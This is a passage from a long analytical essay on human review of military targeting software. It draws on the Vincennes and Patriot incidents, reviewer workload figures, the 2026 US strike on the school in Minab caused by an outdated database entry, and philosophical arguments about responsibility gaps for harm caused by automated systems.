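Newer software has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers about generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step, so the results may contain errors that the researchers missed.

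These averages do not show that an army should remove its reviewers. Most of the experiments scored performance with measures such as accuracy, which usually treat all mistakes as equally bad. In the earlier example of the yards, the commander thought a wrong strike was 20 times as bad as a missed one. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 95 are right and five are wrong. A reviewer blocks three of the wrong ones, but also 15 of the right ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95 to 83 per cent, but the harm falls from 100 units (five wrong strikes at 20 each) to 55 (two wrong strikes at 20 each, and 15 missed ones).

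A reviewer who blocked 18 strikes at random would reduce the harm only from 100 units to about 99 on average. So a reviewer is useful only if the recommendations they block are more likely than the rest to be wrong. A low approval rate alone does not show this, which is one reason the Israeli results cannot show whether soldiers would catch Lavender's errors.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

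On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a slightly different account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to identify it. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and linked it to a military code.

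The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had about four minutes to decide whether to fire. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and thought that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit their belief that they were under attack. The crew seem to have misread correct data more than they distrusted the software. The displays made misreading easier, because the crew had to infer from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying the change in altitude directly.

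During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings.

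According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft changed course. The Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had poor communications with other units, so the crew had little else to check the classification against.

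The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and counted roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. At that ratio, if the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, false alarms would be as common as real ones. The training may have suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq contained mostly friendly aircraft.

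A general instruction to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but it contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The crews needed to know which outputs to trust, and they had one to four minutes to find out.

### Ten minutes each

Reviewers of intelligence reports often have longer than that, but the time depends on how many recommendations they receive. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, about the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, and 20 people review them in eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer gets 50 recommendations, which leaves 9.6 minutes for each one.

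That assumes nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or discusses a difficult case. If two people check each recommendation independently, each check can last only 4.8 minutes. If a proper check takes half an hour, 20 reviewers can finish 320 a day, and the other 680 must wait or be approved largely on trust. Checking all 1,000 would take 63 reviewers. An army that installs the software to reduce its staff is unlikely to employ that many.

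| Recommendations a day | Minutes each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 7 |
| 300 | 32 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 313 |

Lack of time only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. Twenty people spending 9.6 minutes on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 names in 37 working days. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was working almost 30 times as fast. Commanders could have had longer reviews by assigning more staff time or accepting fewer strikes. More time also helps little if reviewers consult only the same outdated file as the software, and outdated intelligence reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

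Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors but makes each one harder to notice. If 90 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations are right, each reviewer sees about five wrong ones a day, compared with one every two days, among about 100 recommendations, if 99 per cent are right. A reviewer who has approved dozens in a row without finding a mistake has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and gets little practice at recognising errors. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants.

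Reviewers who check one target at a time may also miss the harm that comes from the number of targets. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software removes this practical limit. Even if every target on a long list were lawful and correctly identified, the total destruction could be far greater than before. Their argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether armies without such software would hold back or find targets in other ways.

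### Does requiring a reviewer help?

The legal objection to relying on reviewers comes mainly from research on civilian government. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee software in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. These documents rarely cited evidence that people can oversee software effectively, and the research Green reviewed mostly suggested that people cannot do so reliably.

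Green also argues that rules requiring human approval can do harm by creating a "false sense of security". Suppose an agency would never let software with a 10 per cent error rate decide who receives benefits. If a rule allows the same software as long as an official approves each decision, the agency may buy it. If the official then approves nearly everything, the agency is using the software with almost the same error rate. The agency and the vendor can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

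Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer is the main reason for allowing the software at all. It is weaker where the alternative is a person working alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues found in both reviews that people usually do better with AI than without it. An agency that rejected every imperfect system might end up with more errors by relying on people alone. Green accepts that software can sometimes be more accurate and consistent than officials, and he does not want to ban it from government.

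Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself. But she thinks armed forces can improve the result through training, testing and design, because they control how their people work far more than most employers do. Sometimes the best design keeps people's hands off the controls. For catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, the F/A-18 flight manual tells the pilot to "remain out of the loop" and monitor the launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

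That example works because the Navy can test catapult launches thousands of times and see at once whether the aircraft flew. Tests of targeting software rarely give such clear results. Still, other evidence supports Kahn's general point. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, although training may not be the reason. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained its output, and divided tasks were associated with better performance both by people and by people and AI combined. These were only correlations, and the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations.

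Later experiments by Skitka and colleagues found that making people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias. Training that warned them about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews missed about as many problems as people working alone. Training may therefore help reviewers question a target the software proposes, but do little to help them notice an ambulance it has failed to label.

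Green would require an agency to justify the software in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. Public approval would be hard to get for a targeting system because armed forces could not publish every detail of it. But they could measure how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch at a realistic workload, for example by planting test errors. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published such a figure for Maven or Lavender.

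## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The mistake apparently began with an outdated database entry, although at least one US analyst had noticed years earlier that the site seemed to have become a school. No public evidence shows that an AI model chose the target. The strike illustrates how people can defer to an ordinary record that nobody has corrected.

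### The morning of the strike

According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the strike happened on a clear Saturday, a normal school day. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Staff phoned parents to collect the children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and left for a supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

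Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. The Associated Press found that munitions struck at least five buildings there, but could not establish how many hit the school. The number matters because someone who saw what the first missile had hit might have been able to stop a later one.

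The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Munitions experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. A video located by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval base on the same day. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and months later still said, "I don't think it was us."

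Counts of the dead differ. The best documented is from Airwars, which spent months matching names to public information and, according to the Associated Press, identified 157 people: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars estimates the total at 157 to 168. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media counted 168 deaths in all, but CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports the state media count as at least 168 children and 14 teachers. In July Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter in which 25 Democratic senators put the toll at at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Since both Airwars and the senators count roughly 120 children, 168 may originally have been the total for all victims.

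### How the school stayed on the target list

The intended target was a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which the school's building had once been part of. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN reporting by China's state news agency, describes three satellite images. In 2013 the school and the base shared one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 people were apparently playing in the yard. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field covered the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

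The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Central Command used this information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to CNN's sources.

According to the senators' letter, which relies on press reports about the inquiry, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the database staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but the database entry stayed the same.

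Nobody has said publicly what the reviewers looked at. If they only reread the same file, they added no evidence and may have made the entry look more reliable than it was. If they did look at new images, they missed the fence and the playground.

An entry that was right when it was written also becomes less reliable with age. Suppose one military building in 100 changes to civilian use each year. The chance that an entry is still right after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 95 per cent after five years and 91 per cent after nine. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the Minab data as roughly nine years out of date. The real rate of change is unknown, but at this assumed rate, a commander who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of an entry would need to recheck it after about five years.

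Yuan reports that both of the military's target databases, MIDB and MARS, clearly indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to two sources quoted in Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets as the war approached, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, were still out of date when the war began.

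Updating information on mobile targets first made sense, because they move and can do the most harm. But that didn't justify attacking fixed targets without checking them, since a strike on a building can usually be delayed. Commanders may have wanted to hit the naval base before its crews could disperse, but they could have left this building out until someone had checked it.

A lack of staff time is not a very convincing explanation either. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If a basic check takes half an hour, five people could check 1,000 fixed targets in about two and a half working weeks. A large base may take far longer, but even at five hours per target, 42 people could finish in three weeks. However, trained analysts had other urgent work, and it is unclear how much notice they had.

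Reviewers had one more chance to catch the error shortly before the strike. Former officials describe the usual procedure in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, which has been compiled over decades, and people look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But someone who sees only a recent image and an old label has little reason to ask, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Just Security notes that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have found the error either.

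The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the lists. NPR (2026) reports that Hegseth cut the civilian protection effort by about 90 per cent and that Central Command had only one person left working on civilian casualties. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he may not be a neutral witness. He also said that the lists were known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts may have removed a chance to catch the error, but they did not create it, and NPR says it cannot attribute the strike to them.

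The table gives a reading of who or what effectively settled whether the building remained a target.

| Step | Actual authority | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| The building becomes a school, by 2016 | The existing DIA entry | Routine comparison of new images with old ones |
| An analyst questions the entry, 2019 | The entry, because the remark never reached the target database | A link between the two systems |
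| Later reviews | The reviewers, who left the entry unchanged | A rule that every review must use new evidence |
| Preparation for war | Senior commanders, who bypassed the warnings | A block on using old entries without a fresh check |
| Setting the coordinates | The entry, which Central Command's staff accepted | A look at a current image or an online map |
| Final review and approval | Mostly the entry, although officers had formal authority | A comparison of images, or an accurate no-strike list |
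| The strike | The people controlling the missiles, if they could still stop them | A pause to see what the first missile had hit |

In four of the seven rows, actual authority lay mostly with a record that could not recommend anything. Aghion and Tirole's model of the uninformed superior applies too, except that the "subordinate" was a file that nobody had corrected. Delegating the question "is this a military building?" to a database can be reasonable when somebody keeps the database current. At Minab, people continued to rely on the entry even though nobody had kept it current.

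### People, haste or software?

Some early commentators blamed AI, partly because of the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Albergotti's sources instead blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple web search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

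An AI model that searched the web would probably have found the school, but one that read only the target database would have repeated the incorrect entry. Albergotti's article appeared in March, months before CNN reported on the bypassed warnings. It suggested that analysts either overlooked the school or failed to record it in the right place, and only the second explanation fits the 2019 remark.

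CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders, saying that the decision to ignore the warnings contributed directly to the strike. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers. Similarly, an official told the Associated Press about possible systematic shortfalls in how the military analyses and reviews targets. A former Pentagon official told the agency that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

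These accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different steps. Analysts left a wrong entry in the database, and commanders later used it despite a warning. Either group could have prevented the strike. Most of the sources are anonymous, however, and some may work for organisations that would benefit if another took the blame, such as the DIA, which supplied the entry, or Central Command, which used it. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about flaws in its databases, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts, according to The Decoder.

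Maven's role is still unclear, and Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, treats even its use in this strike as unconfirmed. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether AI tools had repeated the old classification or failed to flag it, although officials thought an AI error unlikely. It warns that if Maven drew on the DIA's entry, the system may have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible, since a label on a modern map looks the same whether it is one day or nine years old.

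Software could also have contributed indirectly by increasing the number of targets that staff could prepare. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, but that people may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in the same piece that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". These comments are about the war as a whole. The preparation time described above suggests that, at Minab, people could have kept up with checking fixed targets if commanders had made it a priority.

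The US military made such mistakes long before Maven existed. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. These cases make it hard to argue that automation was necessary for the error at Minab, but automation may still have made it more likely.

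### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule here, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is that anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. In cases of doubt, Article 52 presumes that a school is civilian. The United States has not joined this treaty, but Just Security explains that the duty to verify still binds the country as customary law, meaning rules that states generally accept as binding.

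What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. The duty therefore requires more of an attacker when the target is a building chosen weeks in advance than when it is a launcher that may leave within minutes. Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty, because the target was fixed, the data were years old and ordinary satellite images showed that the building had changed.

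Völkerrechtsblog notes that journalists identified the school from public sources, which suggests that the military could have done so too. The journalists had an easier task because they already knew which building to examine, while the military had to find the wrong entries among thousands of mostly correct ones. But the military had far more staff and better images, and its own databases had indicated that the information needed updating. Völkerrechtsblog also argues that the duty covers every stage of targeting, including those supported by software, so a commander cannot satisfy it merely by accepting the software's output.

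A separate rule, distinction, forbids attacks directed at civilian objects. The strike appears to have broken this rule because the building was a school. However, the United States considers the rule satisfied if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Under that interpretation, compliance again depends on whether the attacker checked enough for the belief to be reasonable. Proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, also depends on whether the attacker checked enough. Planners who thought the building was an empty part of a base would have expected little harm, but only because they trusted the entry.

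Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within two weeks that the military clearly had not taken all feasible precautions, and that the strike was not "a blameless mistake". Whether it was also a war crime is more disputed. According to Just Security, a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would probably fail because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. It adds that commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible for a systemic failure unless somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification.

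The July reports about bypassed warnings weaken that assessment but do not overturn it. As far as anyone has reported, commanders were warned that many entries were old, but not that this building was a school. But a commander who approves enough old entries can be fairly sure that some are wrong without knowing which. If each of 1,000 entries had a 91 per cent chance of being right, as in the example above, about 90 would be wrong.

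Some lawyers think that knowingly taking such a risk could be a crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not by itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failure at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had at least consciously accepted the risk. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) also argues that recklessness may be enough for a war crime.

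A UN fact-finding mission went further and concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, according to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A criminal court would need evidence of what particular people knew, and the military's interviews with those involved are its most likely source.

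Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. Negligence would be enough, so they would not have to prove intent to hit a school. Identifying the person responsible would be difficult, though, because many people relied on the entry over several years. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian official who pressed for targets.

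Iran also has duties. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) asks why a school stood next to a military base, and Amnesty International (2026) urged Iran's authorities to move civilians away from military targets where feasible. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked at the base. None of this made the school a lawful target or relieved the United States of its duty to check the target.

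### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted an initial report in April. Central Command then kept it for further review. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Central Command's commander said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July the senators asked for the full report within a week. In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By early December there was no sign that it had been published. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the August 2021 strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month.

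Cohen reports that Central Command also skipped the DIA review of all relevant images and intelligence that almost always follows a notable strike. By early July, nobody had asked the DIA to review the Minab strike. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control". Its leaders had been angry in 2025 when a similar DIA review contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that an independent inquiry had replaced the usual review. That explanation has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the faulty entry and would have been reviewing its own work.

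According to Cohen's sources, secrecy meant that only a handful of officers could read the interviews from the inquiry, even though US forces were still striking Iran and could have used the lessons. The public still does not know who decided to bypass the warnings, whether that person knew how old the school's entry was, what the final reviewers looked at or whether Maven displayed the building as a target. Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

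Some targeting experts want to connect the military's databases and use more AI to check them, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. Software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An automatic comparison would probably have caught this error because the school had been online for a long time. It would be less useful against an enemy who labelled a barracks as a school on a public map, although a person could then compare the label with other evidence.

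More checking alone would solve only half the problem, because the databases already contained warnings and commanders bypassed them. RUSI asks whether the targeting process still forces someone to check that the data are current. A warning lets a commander who may be in a hurry skip that check. If the software had blocked the release of coordinates from a nine-year-old entry until someone recorded a new look at the building, it would probably have prevented the strike on the school, but it would also have delayed some attacks on real bases.

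## Who is responsible when the system is wrong?

When an army hits the wrong target because of a false report, several people have usually handled the report and believed it, as they did at Minab. Some philosophers argue that if software produced the report, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the harm. They call this a responsibility gap. Whether such gaps exist depends on what makes a person responsible.

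### Control and knowledge

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that others may rightly blame or punish her. The chapter sets out three usual conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have contributed to the outcome through her action, been able to weigh the options and decide for herself, and known the relevant facts.

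Ignorance does not excuse a person who should have known better. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is responsible even if she never learned what red lights mean, because drivers have a duty to learn the rules.

An automated report can leave everyone involved with less knowledge and less control. The engineers who trained the model know the most about how it works, but they cannot foresee which truck it will misread and have no say in whether anyone fires. The analyst can reject a label but often cannot find out what produced it. The commander can call off the strike but may see only a one-line conclusion.

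The handbook chapter compares a soldier who kills a man with a pistol to one who orders a drone to fire after a defect has caused it to identify the wrong man. It suggests that most people would still hold the drone's operator responsible, but less than the soldier with the pistol, because the false information came from the drone. The size of that difference should depend on what the operator could have checked.

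### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells the owner how a machine will behave, and by using it that way the owner takes over responsibility for the results. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn:

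1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can predict exactly what a learning machine will do in a particular case, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its original program.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either the manufacturer or the operator responsible for some of the harm it does.
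4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and nobody could have predicted this one.

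Much intelligence software does not keep learning in this way, because developers train a model and leave it unchanged until the next update. This weakens the second premise but does not refute it. As Matthias points out, engineers cannot see what a neural network has learned by inspecting it and can only test it, so a fixed model may still surprise them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he says, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives cannot learn who decided to kill and why.

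Sparrow then rules out the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the system's limits, or if they could neither predict nor control its choices. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because her orders influenced the choice but did not determine it. The machine is not responsible because a responsible party must be a fit subject for punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. If the army blamed the commander anyway, it would be punishing her for something she did not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the commander.

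He accepts that accidents sometimes happen in war without anyone being responsible. His objection is to a weapon that makes this typical.

The step about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument applies only to a machine that chooses in some fuller sense, which he admits remains "somewhat mysterious". The aircraft he imagines might even act out of revenge for destroyed robots. A detector mistaking a truck for a missile launcher seems much more like a shell landing off target.

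### When a person approves the strike

Sparrow agrees that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid his problem for some time. He expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because human approval is slow and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. He also thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. Suppose an AI system interprets radar data to mark each nearby aircraft on a fighter pilot's display as friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the system marked it as a foe, Sparrow asks, can we still hold the pilot responsible?

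Matthias gives another reason to doubt that approval solves the problem. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. A specialist could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if one were available, nobody would need the program. *Who Holds the Reins*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, adds that oversight may be illusory when the person relies on the same inputs as the machine.

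These are good objections to the idea that a signature guarantees responsibility, but the commander's approval still matters. If the strike would not have happened without her consent, she controlled whether it happened, and the remaining doubt is about what she knew or should have known. Even if she could not check the report, she could have known that nobody had checked it and refused for that reason.

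Blame therefore depends heavily on how much time a person has to check the system's output. The pilot may have two seconds and no other source, so it may be unfair to blame him. A commander planning a strike on a building has days. She may still make an honest mistake after every reasonable check, but that was also true when her information came from a human informant.

### Accepting a known risk

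The handbook chapter replies to Matthias and Sparrow with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew that one was possible and chose to drive anyway, so most people would hold him responsible. Similarly, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians, even if she cannot know when or where.

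Matthias anticipated a reply like this. He wrote in a footnote that a statistic about a machine's reliability is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. That is true of a single error. But a commander who approves 200 strikes using a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time can expect about ten of them to be wrong, even if she cannot tell which. Although she does not control each outcome, she controls the risk, because she could have chosen fewer strikes or more checks.

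This reply covers only risks that she knew about or should have known about. If the true error rate was 30 per cent and the developer had reported 5 per cent, she did not knowingly accept the additional 25 percentage points. The handbook chapter acknowledges that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Accepting a risk is not always wrong. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that a commander may also do wrong by refusing a more precise and tightly constrained AI system in favour of a familiar but less discriminating human process. If people would have made 20 mistakes in those 200 strikes, using the system was probably the better choice. The commander would still have to answer for the ten mistakes, but she could justify her decision to use the system.

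Two other replies try to find a responsible person more directly. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that whoever starts the system is responsible, because nothing would have happened otherwise. That shows only that the person was a cause, which isn't enough to make them responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give that person a strong reason to insist on testing. But it would be fair only if the person were free to refuse and had the power to withdraw the machines, since otherwise the army would just be choosing a scapegoat in advance.

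### Soldiers, children and machines

Commanders already answer for subordinates whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and answering for software is similar up to a point. A commander chooses which units to send, trains them and limits what they may do, and she can also choose, test and limit software.

But when a soldier commits a crime, the soldier can be blamed, not only the commander. Sparrow therefore compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks nobody controls an army of children, and that responsibility for the civilians they kill is as hard to assign as it is with autonomous weapons.

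The handbook chapter uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion, that the officer who armed the child is responsible. She surely is, but mainly because arming a child is wrong in itself, whereas using a well-tested detector is not. The example therefore shows that an officer can be responsible for choices made by someone she does not control, but it does not show that she is equally to blame whenever software makes a mistake.

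### Is there a special gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a person, that person can answer for it and there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine cannot appropriately be blamed either, then no one can, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed.

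The second half of this dilemma is less convincing than the first. Software often replaces a person who would have been responsible for the same error, so its errors differ from a lightning strike, for which nobody expects to find a culprit. If a careless analyst had labelled a drilling rig as a launcher, the victims' families could have blamed the analyst. If a model makes the same mistake and nobody was careless, the families lose the chance to blame someone, even if they have no right to blame anyone else.

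Tigard also suggests that people can respond to harm by holding designers or users to account, or by improving the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that fixing a neural network after it fails does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. It also argues that penalties probably won't match the harm the network caused, because its workings are opaque.

Tigard is right that the supposed responsibility gap is not unique to machines. *Find the Gap* notes that people often lack knowledge of their actions or control over them, and still hold one another responsible. If lacking either were enough to remove responsibility, few people would be responsible for what they do.

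Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem with AI is that too many people are responsible. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care and perhaps an apology. On this view, anyone who contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. When software causes a death, that can include its engineers, testers and users.

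Kiener's view explains well what people owe after a blameless error. It does not completely refute Matthias and Sparrow, because they were asking who could fairly be blamed, and Kiener's lorry driver cannot be. It may also be hard to apply, since a family that asks 200 engineers for an explanation may hear only that each of them did their best.

The handbook chapter argues that a responsibility gap, if there were one, might not matter, because engineers can prevent a repeat without anyone being punished and people can honour the dead in other ways, such as a funeral. Danaher sees an advantage in some gaps, because they can spare people the burden of making tragic choices themselves. But somebody still needs a duty to make the repair, and the relatives still need an explanation of the death, which a funeral does not provide.

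### Many hands

There may also be so many people responsible for a harm that outsiders cannot work out each one's share. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the ship had no light to show the captain that they were open. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to distinguish this "problem of many hands" from a responsibility gap, since several people were at fault and the difficulty was establishing who was responsible for what.

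British prosecutors charged the ferry company and several individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. To convict the company, prosecutors had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to represent it, and they could not. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a court look at how senior managers organised the work as a whole, but exempts combat operations.

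Software makes responsibility harder to assign because its parts also interact. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes this as a "problem of many things". A targeting platform may combine a dozen models from different suppliers that each passed their own tests, and the error may arise only when one model uses another's output.

Kiener warns against dividing responsibility like a pie. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. The same should hold for negligence. An analyst who skips a check because three other people will look at the report is as careless as one who skips it when working alone.

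### The moral crumple zone

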